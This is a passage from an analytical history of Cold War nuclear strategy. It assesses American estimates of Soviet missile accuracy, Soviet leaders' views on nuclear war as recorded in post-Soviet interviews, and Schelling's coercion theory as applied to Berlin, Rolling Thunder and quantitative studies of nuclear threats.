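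Wohlstetter had not based his argument on a missile gap, and he thought comparing the two sides' totals was irrelevant. But he warned that "at critical junctures in the 1960's" the United States might lack the power to deter an attack, and this warning was wrong for the early 1960s. The 1961 estimate judged that Soviet missiles gravely threatened some American cities but were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

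The Air Force did protect its bombers, so the warning may have helped prevent the attack it described. That would not explain why the Soviet Union had only four missiles to attack with.

Wohlstetter was more accurate about technology. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), he and Hoffman warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade. It flew one in 1957 and had a large force by the late 1960s. Wohlstetter was right that the Soviet Union would gain a significant capability to attack without warning, but it came later than he forecast, and by then the United States had moved much of its own force into silos and submarines.

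After 1961, American forecasters went from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. They thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred intercontinental launchers, and a later estimate in the State Department records projected 250 to 350 for mid-1965. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254, not counting the oldest types (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*).

In a 1974 study, Wohlstetter checked 51 American predictions of Soviet strategic forces from the 1960s and found that most had been too low. He was arguing against the popular theory that American exaggeration of Soviet forces drove the arms race. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), thought that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the related claim that Soviet weapons policy merely responded to American threats.

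The study was a useful correction, but it started in the 1960s and so left out the bomber gap and the worst of the missile gap. Over the whole period, the forecasters had no consistent bias. They first guessed much too high and then too low, which suggests that they were partly reacting to their last mistake.

### The window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s, the worry had moved from bombers to the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the United States kept in underground silos. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. One missile could now threaten several silos, so an attacker might destroy more missiles than it used. In the late 1970s, analysts commonly calculated that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of the American land-based missiles with only 210 of its own 1,400.

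The United States would still have its bombers and submarines. But those who feared the attack argued that these were fit mainly for hitting cities, since only land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. If the president used the bombers and submarines against Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. He might therefore do nothing, and Soviet leaders who knew this could push harder in disputes around the world without ever launching the attack. People called the years from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived the "window of vulnerability".

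The official estimates did not at first support this. When the new Soviet missiles appeared, American intelligence thought half their warheads would land within about 470 meters of the target. This distance, called the circular error probable, is the usual measure of a missile's accuracy. With that accuracy the missiles were no great threat to silos, and the agencies did not expect a serious threat until the mid-to-late 1980s.

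In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, review the same intelligence as its own analysts. The panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. The agency's analysts disputed the panel's findings on missile accuracy, but later estimates generally moved to about 400 meters.

That change was small, but a larger one followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing upgraded versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently took these for a new generation they had not expected until the 1980s. They estimated the accuracy at 220 to 280 meters, which would make the missiles very dangerous to silos.

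Outsiders had always found accuracy hard to judge. They could count silos from space, but had to infer how well a guidance system worked. An early *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's records states that it relied heavily on the general state of technology and on analogy with American missiles.

Podvig checked the estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry. According to Soviet test records and planning documents, the upgraded missiles were accurate to about 350 to 430 meters. The test flights were shorter than a wartime flight to the United States, so the missiles may have been less accurate in a war. The earlier models were accurate only to 650 or 700 meters, so even the 470-meter estimate from before Team B overstated their accuracy. In 1985, American intelligence revised its figure for one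 of the main missiles from about 220 meters to about 390.

### How one number changed the answer

A short calculation shows why 150 meters mattered so much. The standard public formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where C is the accuracy and R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. If the two are equal, P is one half, because half the warheads land within C.

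Podvig assumed that a Minuteman silo would fail at a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch, that 85 percent of Soviet missiles would work, and that no warhead's explosion would destroy another arriving warhead. For a half-megaton warhead exploding at ground level, standard blast formulas give a lethal radius of about 330 meters.

At an accuracy of 220 meters, R/C is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Raising 0.5 to that power gives 0.21, so a working warhead has a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Because some warheads fail, the chance for each one launched is 67 percent. The silo has a 33 percent chance of surviving one warhead and an 11 percent chance of surviving two, so about 110 of 1,000 silos would survive if two warheads were launched at each.

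| Accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Chance that two warheads destroy a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | Best American estimate for Soviet missiles | 89% | about 110 |
| 280 m | Worst American estimate | 77% | about 225 |
| 350 m | Best figure in Soviet documents | 63% | about 370 |
| 430 m | Worst figure in Soviet documents | 49% | about 510 |

The first two rows nearly match the official estimate of 1981, which gave the Soviet Union a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying a silo with two warheads, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. With the Soviet figures, the number of surviving silos roughly doubles or more. The same calculation leaves about 800 surviving silos for the missiles in service when Team B reported, which had 0.4-megaton warheads and an accuracy of 700 meters.

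Accuracy has such a large effect because the formula squares the miss distance. Halving that distance helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

The American analysts had reasoned correctly from the number they had. Podvig's simple model matched their results when he used their assumptions about accuracy and yield. When he used the Soviet figures and the missiles actually deployed in each year, he found that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. The Soviet Union had missiles with an accuracy of 220 meters by then, but it had deployed the first of them only in 1988.

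Even a correct accuracy figure would not have proved the rest of the argument, which depended on a president too frightened to retaliate. American intelligence calculated in 1980 that the bombers and submarines alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. RAND's 1956 study had deliberately counted every American force that could retaliate, while the later argument almost equated losing the land-based missiles with losing the whole force.

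In 1983, a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been a main reason for building the MX.

### Whose forces were vulnerable?

The claim that a vulnerable force is dangerous has held up much better than the claim that American forces were so vulnerable. Some of the best support for the first claim comes from the Soviet side. In the late 1960s, Soviet officials and missile designers argued over whether to keep their poorly protected missiles, which were of little use except in a first strike, or pay for ones that could survive an attack. The dispute was so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". The Soviets chose to put missiles with several warheads in stronger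 silos, and later built mobile launchers. They had recognized the distinction between striking first and striking second that Wohlstetter had been pressing on the Americans.

The Soviets had more reason to worry than the Americans did. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles, all at unprotected sites, while the United States was considering a first strike. In 1979, about 40 percent of Soviet silos could still withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. None was built to withstand more than 1,500, although some American estimates were 5,000 or higher. Podvig calculates that about 300 of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles would have been available for retaliation after an American first strike. The American Minuteman force would have kept a larger share of its missiles after a Soviet attack, assuming the accuracies given in the Soviet documents,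 and the Soviet Union relied far more on land-based missiles than the United States did.

The two American alarms also led to different remedies. RAND's protective measures were cheap and made sense across a wide range of guesses about Soviet strength. The window of vulnerability helped justify the MX and a new submarine missile, the Trident II, both accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. The case for these missiles relied much more than the case for RAND's measures on a single estimate, which turned out to be wrong. The MX also had the fault that Wohlstetter had found in the Thor and Jupiter missiles. It was a powerful first-strike weapon, but it was based in silos that its own supporters believed could not survive an attack.

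## Did Soviet leaders think the way the theorists assumed?

To judge what Soviet forces were for, American strategists also needed to understand how Soviet leaders thought, and by the late 1970s they had three conflicting accounts.

The theory of mutual assured destruction implied that the opponent accepted that both countries were vulnerable and considered this fairly safe. Raymond Garthoff, who had helped negotiate the 1972 arms-control agreements, thought that Soviet leaders regarded a balance based on mutual deterrence as basically stable.

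Richard Pipes, who had led the Team B review in 1976, disagreed. The next year, in a *Commentary* essay called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", he argued that scientists and economists had shaped American strategy, while generals set Soviet strategy and saw nuclear weapons as decisive in a war that one side would win. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes his view that the Soviets believed the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society."

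Other strategists imagined an opponent who would bargain during a nuclear war. Henry Kissinger argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) that the two sides could fight with nuclear weapons and still keep to rules, such as sparing certain cities and using no bomb above 500 kilotons. He largely gave up the idea within a few years. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranged conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political crisis to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything. More than half the rungs came after the first deliberate use of a nuclear weapon, and Kahn thought governments could pause and bargain as a war escalated.

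In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, made limited nuclear strikes part of declared American policy. He worried that Moscow would no longer believe a threat to destroy Soviet cities in defense of Western Europe, since the United States would lose its own cities in return. According to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), Schlesinger hoped the Soviets would not escalate after a small American strike, but he thought that even if they believed every nuclear war must become total, that belief would also deter them.

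### The interviews

The best evidence on Soviet thinking comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon. It contains interviews with 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven Americans. John Hines, a Russian-speaking former US Army officer who had analyzed Soviet strategy for the government, conducted most of the Soviet interviews in Moscow in the early 1990s.

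The Soviet interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, which planned Soviet wars. Another was Vitalii Kataev, the Party adviser whose papers Podvig used to check missile accuracy. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret strategy manual, gave seven interviews.

Hines asked as many people as he could the same questions, tried to interview each one alone, and went back to the best informed over several years. He taped some interviews, but others survive only as notes or as summaries he wrote from memory soon afterward. He had little choice but to rely on testimony, because Russian archives had opened almost none of the relevant military records from after 1963.

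### Did anyone in Moscow expect to win?

In June 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the leading Soviet institute for missile research, presented calculations to a Defense Ministry council. They showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, was at the meeting.

Four years later the General Staff showed the political leadership what an American first strike might do. In its model, the strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. Danilevich recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, were visibly terrified. The exercise included real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to push a button at the right moment. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was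 only an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise for at least 18 years.

The General Staff also came to doubt that nuclear weapons would help it in Europe. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modeled a European war for military intelligence, described simulations from the early 1970s in which the use of 2 percent of the available weapons stopped all operations for two days while the surviving commanders worked out what they had left. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations.

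The same interviews partly support Pipes. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that "we thought that we could win a nuclear war" by striking the Americans and then exploiting Soviet advantages in other forces. He said that until the early 1980s planners had believed survival was possible. The General Staff had suppressed the 1972 findings as too damaging to morale, and later models assumed that more warheads would fail or miss, which made the results easier to accept. Grechko, who ran the Defense Ministry until 1976, favored a massive pre-emptive strike and resisted spending on stronger silos. He compared waiting to retaliate with the mistakes of 1941, when Germany had attacked by surprise.

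Pipes was therefore right about much of the official doctrine and about some of the generals. But he was wrong in his main claim, that the Soviet Union thought it could win a nuclear war. The political leaders seem to have dreaded such a war, and many of the soldiers and scientists who had studied it most closely did not expect a victory worth having. The account of Brezhnev's shaking hand relies on Danilevich's memory of an event twenty years earlier, but it is not the only evidence.

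Deterrence theory's more basic assumption, that fear of retaliation would weigh heavily on Soviet leaders, was correct. Soviet officers rarely used the word "deterrence" for their own policy, but General Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed the rocket forces' research institute, said they spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe it could attack without a devastating reply. In July 1969, during the dispute over protecting missiles, the Soviet Defense Council endorsed a force that could strike back. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, had argued that the country needed one to deter an American attack.

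### Deterred, but not reassured

Soviet leaders did not conclude that mutual vulnerability made them safe. Danilevich said they never considered it desirable, and the interviewees described the balance as something that new technology could upset at any time. The Soviets estimated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Nearly all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

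Part of this fear came from mirror imaging. In the mid-1960s Soviet engineers set off large conventional charges near test silos and found that an explosion at ground level, even a kilometer away, could jam a silo's door or drive the silo three meters out of the ground. They estimated from models that a nuclear explosion in the air would be no more than a quarter as effective. They assumed American scientists had found the same thing. Satellite photographs then showed American silos with fairly thin covers, grouped close to each other and to their control centers. The General Staff decided nobody would build such silos for missiles meant to survive an attack, so the missiles had to be for striking first.

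American planners, by contrast, counted a Soviet missile as destroyed only if satellites could detect permanent damage, and they thought air bursts were the best way to wreck a silo's door. Each side seems to have assumed that the other measured damage the same way.

American observers made a similar mistake about why the Soviets shortened their missiles' launch times. Early Soviet missiles needed five or six hours for fueling and two or three more for fitting the warhead. A retaliatory strike would probably have come too late, so Soviet planners relied on pre-emption. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute. Most American observers thought the purpose of the faster launch was to pre-empt more quickly, but the interviewees said it was to launch the missiles before American warheads landed, which made pre-emption less necessary.

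They were not confident that this would work. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' science committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack, largely because its communications would fail. The rocket forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. Soviet leaders formally renounced pre-emption around 1980, but Hines thinks the military never fully gave it up and might have returned to it in a crisis.

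Soviet fears of an American first strike had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya point out that the American war plan consistently included a pre-emptive option. Schelling's model of mutual fear therefore describes the Soviet side better than Garthoff's account of a stable balance. Those who claimed that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability were right that the Soviets were deterred but wrong that they found the balance stable.

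Brendan Green and Austin Long put more weight on this anxiety in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017). They argued that late in the Cold War Soviet leaders seriously doubted their ability to retaliate, and that American improvements in counterforce were a main reason. This challenges Hines's conclusion that fear had restrained the Soviets so thoroughly since the Cuban missile crisis that later refinements in American strategy may have been unnecessary. If Green and Long are right, American weapons did affect Soviet thinking, though a government that doubts it can retaliate may become more cautious in peacetime and quicker to fire in a crisis.

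### Could a nuclear war stay limited?

Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s the Soviets dismissed Western theories of escalation control either as deception or as the work of academics with little grasp of reality. Their official position was that they would respond massively to any use of nuclear weapons against them.

In private the General Staff was less certain, and from 1978 it debated limited replies. If the Americans launched 20 nuclear strikes, Soviet forces might answer with 15 or 30, though planners thought it best to match the number and hit similar targets. One plan assigned six missiles to Europe and two to the continental United States, so that the Americans could not keep the war away from their own territory. Danilevich admitted that the officers closest to this planning had no idea how a limited exchange would turn out, though they expected it to last a few days at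 most.

Kataev, who had worked closely with the Soviet leadership for 18 years, repeated the official line about a full response. Hines then asked him what the leaders would really have done if three American missiles had hit isolated military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East. Kataev stood up, hesitated for a long time and said, "I just don't know."

For escalation control to work, the Soviets had to be willing to consider restraint, and their commanders had to recognize a small strike as small and then wait. Lieutenant General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, described a different plan to Hines and colleagues. The General Staff expected to detect NATO's preparations, such as crews fitting warheads to missiles, and wanted to hit the launchers before they fired. Hines asked whether the strike would be limited if NATO was preparing only about ten weapons. Batenin doubted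 it, because striking in time would be difficult enough. Under this plan, the Soviets might have struck before the United States could launch the limited strike it meant as a signal.

Soviet weapons were also badly suited to sending signals. The Soviet Union did not deploy nuclear artillery in Europe until 1982, and some of its missiles for use there carried 400-kiloton warheads, more than twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. NATO might not have recognized a reply with such weapons as restrained, even if Moscow meant it to be.

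The Soviet expectation that a nuclear war would spread helped deterrence but made escalation control less likely to work. It gave the General Staff a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, and by the late 1970s the staff planned to win in Europe with conventional forces alone, while its new SS-20 missiles discouraged NATO from using nuclear weapons. But a commander who expects a war to become total has little reason to hold back after the first nuclear explosion, and good reason to fire before he loses his weapons. Schlesinger may well have been right that the Soviets would also be deterred by their disbelief that a nuclear war could be kept limited, but that disbelief did not make a limited strike any safer to carry out.

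Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, opposed limited nuclear war partly because he thought NATO would be more willing to start one if it expected Soviet restraint. He wanted the threat of a massive response to look automatic, which was close to Schelling's advice about commitment. This also meant that the Soviets hid any interest they had in restraint from the people who were counting on it.

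The assumption that Soviet leaders thought in terms of escalation control was wrong for most of the 1970s and partly right after that. Whether a nuclear war would have stayed limited can't be tested.

### What the war plans add

Archives from members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, let historians check the officers' recollections. After German reunification, the German Defense Ministry studied East German military records and reported that many Pact exercises in the late 1970s and early 1980s included nuclear strikes, some of them surprise first strikes. These findings seem to contradict Akhromeev and others, who insisted that the Soviet Union never intended to use nuclear weapons first.

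The historian Beatrice Heuser read the same records and found that in these exercises NATO was always the first to prepare to use nuclear weapons, and the Pact then tried to strike before NATO could. Her finding matches Batenin's account, but it is fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because almost any government would write its exercises so that the enemy started the war.

The plans are better evidence of what Soviet commanders thought armies could do after nuclear weapons had gone off. A 1964 plan for the Czechoslovak army, which historians found in Prague, gave it 131 nuclear missiles and bombs and sent it toward Lyon. The planners evidently expected troops to keep advancing across a nuclear battlefield. Heuser found that by the late 1970s the Soviets were trying to develop a way to win with conventional weapons alone, which supports the officers' claim that the General Staff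 had lost confidence in nuclear ones. Pipes may have been describing a doctrine that Soviet planners were already starting to abandon. Hines similarly criticizes American analysts who, in the early 1980s, quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were current.

### How far can the witnesses be trusted?

The interviewees sometimes contradicted each other and themselves. Akhromeev said that pre-emption had been technically impossible until very recently, while other officers said the Soviet Union had relied on it in the 1960s. In 1990 Danilevich denied there had been any plan to take all of Europe, but two years later he told Hines and colleagues that some plans called for an advance to the English Channel. The interviewees disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed "Dead Hand", a system designed to launch Soviet missiles automatically if an attack killed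 the leadership. The officers also had an obvious interest in seeming cautious.

Hines, too, had a stake in what the interviews showed. In the early 1980s he had argued inside the US government that the Soviets wanted to avoid nuclear war, and he believed that his superiors had suppressed his findings. The interviews largely vindicated him. He also concluded that senior American officials had understood Moscow better than the analysts had, but the comparison was unfair because he interviewed the officials in late 1991, when they knew how the Cold War had ended, and judged the analysts by what they had written during it.

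The most disputed finding is that the arms industry, more than military strategy, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built. Kataev recalled a factory director who asked Dmitrii Ustinov, Grechko's successor as defense minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. The director asked how else he would feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles. American intelligence saw the Soviet surplus as a reserve for continuing a nuclear war after the first exchange.

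Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office sponsored the study, doubted its argument about industry's role in setting force levels. His doubts are reasonable, since many of the officers who blamed industry had been losing arguments to the arms makers for years, and blaming industry also made the General Staff look less responsible for the buildup. Kataev is a stronger witness because he had worked in the Party department that represented the arms makers. But the interviewees also said that the leadership wanted superiority, so industry's influence alone can't explain the buildup.

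The testimony does undermine the assumption that the Soviet Union acted as a single strategist. Soviet policy often came more from bargains among people who wanted different things than from the calculations of Wohlstetter's "reasonable Russian." At the 1969 meeting, the Defense Council had to choose between two new missiles, one better protected than the other, and ordered both. Grechko tried to avoid signing the decision by leaving his country house through the back door when an official arrived with the papers. Brezhnev hardly governed after a heart attack in 1976.

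Team B had called mirror imaging perhaps the gravest cause of American error about Soviet aims. That was a fair criticism of people who assumed that Moscow had accepted vulnerability because Washington had. Hines argues that Team B and its allies made the same kind of mistake by attributing to the Soviets the strategy they wanted the United States to adopt. One senior American strategist admitted to Hines that he had used the image of tough Soviet war planners to pressure Americans who refused to think about fighting a nuclear war. Translation made matters worse. Some American analysts translated the ordinary Russian word for war as "war-fighting", while Soviet translators used a word for "deterrence" that meant frightening people.

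Nathan Leites, a RAND analyst who had studied Soviet writings for decades, came closer than most to describing how Soviet leaders thought. His *Soviet Style in War* (1982) concluded that they doubted they could pre-empt effectively and leaned toward launching under attack, which is roughly what the interviewees later said. Leites also suspected that they threatened all-out retaliation in peacetime because the threat was useful, and that they might show more restraint once a war had begun. The General Staff's secret work on limited replies makes such restraint plausible, but even Kataev could not say whether the leadership would have chosen a limited reply.

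## Did threats and measured force change opponents' behaviour as bargaining theory said?

Schelling's theory of coercion assumed less about Soviet leaders than Kahn's ladder did. It required only that they feared nuclear war and would give way when it became more likely, even if they did not believe that governments could fight one in stages.

Bargaining theory began with the problem that an opponent has little reason to believe a threat if carrying it out would destroy both sides. One answer was commitment, which means making it very hard or impossible to back down. For example, the American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the Soviets would have had to kill American soldiers to take the city, and a president would then have found it hard to stay out of a war.

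Schelling's other answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later explained it with two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, since he would die too. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives him what he wants. In a crisis, the slip might be a false alarm or a local battle that neither government could stop.

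How much risk of war each side will accept depends on what it would lose by giving way and what it would lose in a war. If those losses are L and W, it should stand firm only while the chance of war is below L/W, assuming that the opponent will yield if war does not come first. Suppose war would be 100 times as bad for Washington as losing West Berlin, and 200 times as bad for Moscow as dropping its demands. Washington should then accept up to a 1 percent chance of war and Moscow only half a percent, so Moscow should back down first. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking.

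He expected compellence to be harder than deterrence, partly because it needs a deadline. A government that gives in to a compellent threat also has to change course in public, whereas one that is deterred from attacking can say it never planned to. Before giving in, the threatened government needs some assurance that further demands won't follow.

In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report, Preble and Ruiz (2026) deny that deterrence and compellence belong together. In their view, deterrence protects what a state already has, usually something vital, while compellence tends to concern lesser interests, for which few people would believe a threat of nuclear war. This distinction works well for attacks on a state's own territory, the only kind of deterrence they discuss, but Berlin was harder to classify. The United States was trying to deter an attack on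 the city, but if the Soviets closed the roads to it, Washington would have to compel them to reopen the roads.

### A nuclear signal over Berlin

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would cancel the Western powers' right to keep troops in West Berlin. Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, for a plan. *Report by Dean Acheson* called for an early, secret decision to accept nuclear war rather than give in to Khrushchev's demands. Without that decision, Acheson wrote, the policy would be a bluff, and disaster would follow if the Soviets called it.

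In his paper of July 5, Schelling looked for a threat that did not depend on a president's willingness to start an all-out war. As Gavin recounts, Schelling thought the Soviets would not believe an early threat of full-scale attack. He thought using nuclear weapons to win a local battle was little better, because the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. He proposed using a small number of them to show Moscow that general war was getting closer. The United States should "plan for a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", possibly including a strike on Soviet territory, while sending messages to Moscow and showing visible restraint. Schelling thought the Soviets might answer with a few nuclear weapons of their own, and he wanted officials to work out in advance how to interpret that reply.

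McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the paper in the president's weekend reading. In his *Memorandum for the President* (1961), he called it "very intelligent" and complained that Pentagon plans still contained a "hideous jump" from conventional war to a single all-out blast. Bundy later noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy.

It is less clear what Kennedy would have done with it. On October 3 he asked his advisers whether a nuclear war over Berlin would stay limited. A week later they discussed a plan called "Poodle Blanket". Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, had helped write it, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. The plan's last stage had three steps: selective nuclear attacks to show that the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons, limited use of them on the battlefield, and general nuclear war. The first step closely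 resembles Schelling's proposal, though that does not prove it came from him. Kennedy asked whether the first two steps could happen without leading to the third.

Nitze told the president that small strikes would tempt the Soviets to launch a strategic attack, so the United States should seriously consider launching one first. McNamara disagreed. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, Nitze dismissed Schelling's idea as "kind of a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would then use twelve, until somebody decided to take advantage of striking first.

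Nitze had good reason to worry that a Soviet commander who had just seen an American nuclear explosion might fire his few unprotected long-range missiles before he lost them. Schelling's own model of surprise attack implied the same danger. But Nitze's alternative was to start the all-out war that Schelling was trying to avoid, and it relied on destroying nearly every Soviet weapon that could reach the United States or its allies.

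Kennedy never had to choose between them. On August 13, East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from fleeing to the West. Allied troops could easily have knocked down the first barriers, but even Nitze thought that too risky. On October 17, Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Kennedy approved the "Poodle Blanket" sequence six days later. At the end of the month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the wall and then withdrew, and Western troops stayed in West Berlin.

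Nitze believed that American nuclear superiority had made Khrushchev back down. But the United States had much the same advantage in 1958, when Khrushchev first made his demands, and in the summer of 1961, when he approved the wall. *Living in the Question* (Gould 2003) contains transcripts of a Harvard project in which former officials and scholars discussed what Khrushchev had wanted. Some American officials at the time thought he was trying to break up NATO by showing that the United States would not defend Berlin. If so, he failed. Others thought he mainly wanted to keep East Germany from collapsing, in which case the wall gave him much of what he wanted.

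Either way, the crisis did not test Schelling's proposal, because nobody sent a nuclear signal. We cannot know whether Moscow would have understood one, but Soviet officers' later accounts of their plans give little reason for confidence that it would have.

### Bombing North Vietnam

The United States tried a version of the theory without nuclear weapons in Vietnam. By 1964 it was supporting South Vietnam against an insurgency that the Communist government of North Vietnam directed and supplied. Late that year John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and a friend and protégé of Schelling's, helped draw up a plan for a "progressive squeeze". American aircraft would bomb less important targets in the North first and slowly move on to more valuable ones, while Washington offered to negotiate. In Schelling's terms, fear of further damage would do more to persuade North Vietnam's leaders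 than the damage already done. The military chiefs wanted a fast, heavy campaign instead.

The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, a 2005 article that History News Network reprinted, that McNaughton asked Schelling for advice before the bombing began. They talked for more than an hour and tried to think of something the United States could demand that Hanoi stop doing. It had to be something that Hanoi would be willing to stop, that Washington could quickly confirm had stopped, and that Hanoi could not resume once the bombing ended. They could not think of anything that met these conditions. Schelling did say that a campaign should last only a few weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would.

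President Johnson began the campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, in March 1965 and ended it in the fall of 1968. He and his advisers chose many of the targets themselves, kept the bombers away from the centers of Hanoi and the port of Haiphong for long periods, and paused the bombing several times to see whether North Vietnam would respond.

Hanoi did not do what Washington wanted. According to the North's official military history, it had begun sending whole regiments south in late 1964, hoping to win before the Americans could intervene in strength. It sent many more after the bombing started. It also moved people out of the cities, scattered its fuel stores and factories, and obtained air defenses from the Soviet Union and engineering troops from China. In 1966 a panel of scientists working for the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability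 to support the war in the South. War games that American officials played in 1964 had suggested a similar outcome.

Washington may also have seen a signal from Hanoi where none was sent. In February 1965 Communist forces attacked an American base at Pleiku while Bundy was visiting South Vietnam. Officials in Washington saw the attack as a deliberate challenge from Hanoi and ordered reprisal raids, which soon led to Rolling Thunder. At a conference in Hanoi in 1997, the Vietnamese general Dang Vu Hiep said that local commanders had planned the attack themselves and had not known that Bundy was in the country. This is one man's account, given three decades later.

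The best evidence that the bombing gave Washington some leverage is that Hanoi agreed to meet the Americans within days of Johnson's decision in March 1968 to halt most of the raids. Hanoi had insisted that the bombing stop before any talks, so Johnson had something to trade. But he got only talks in return, and Hanoi kept its troops in the South.

In his 1987 dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter agrees that Rolling Thunder did little for Johnson's goal of a stable, non-Communist South Vietnam, and partly blames Johnson's political controls over the bombing. He judges that the air campaigns of 1972 had considerably different results. Those results are poor evidence for the conclusion of some air officers that a heavier attack in 1965 would have succeeded, because the war had changed. By 1972 the North was invading with tanks and large regular units that needed a great deal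 of fuel and ammunition, whereas in 1965 its forces in the South needed only a few truckloads of outside supplies a day. Nixon was also asking for less than Johnson had.

Accounts differ on how much responsibility Schelling bears for the bombing campaign. Kaplan gives him a crucial role in the strategy of punitive bombing, and Gavin also traces the campaign to his ideas, by way of McNaughton. A 2005 post on the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, written in reply to another critic, argues that such accounts misread Schelling and exaggerate his part in the war. Johnson would probably have been cautious even without bargaining theory, because he feared that a sudden, heavy attack would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea.

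Schelling's advice to stop after a few weeks also counts in his favor. But he did not treat the bombing campaign as a misuse of his ideas while it was going on. In *Arms and Influence* he discussed it as an example of coercion and considered how the United States might use similar coercion against China. He thought Washington would be sure to consider nuclear weapons in that case. Schelling and McNaughton gave the bombing much of its rationale, but it is hard to show that they caused it.

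### Counting threats

A few cases can't show how often coercion works, so some political scientists have studied large numbers of them. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) uses a dataset of more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands from nuclear-armed states even when nobody mentioned nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, explains that many scholars think the weapons put pressure on an opponent without an explicit threat.

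*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that nuclear-armed states got their way 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states did even worse against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 percent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using them to punish an opponent would do great harm to the state that used them.

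These percentages rely on few cases. The nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies about 50 attempts, and six more successes would have closed the gap. The percentages are therefore better evidence against a large nuclear advantage than for a nuclear disadvantage.

Matthew Kroenig, in a study published in the same journal issue, asked whether the nuclear state with more warheads tends to win. He used 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. The state with more warheads achieved its main goals slightly more than half the time, and the state with fewer about 15 percent of the time. Kroenig's explanation builds on Schelling's competition in risk-taking. A state with a larger arsenal can destroy more of its opponent's weapons, so it expects to lose less in a war (a smaller W in the arithmetic above) and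 can accept a greater risk of one.

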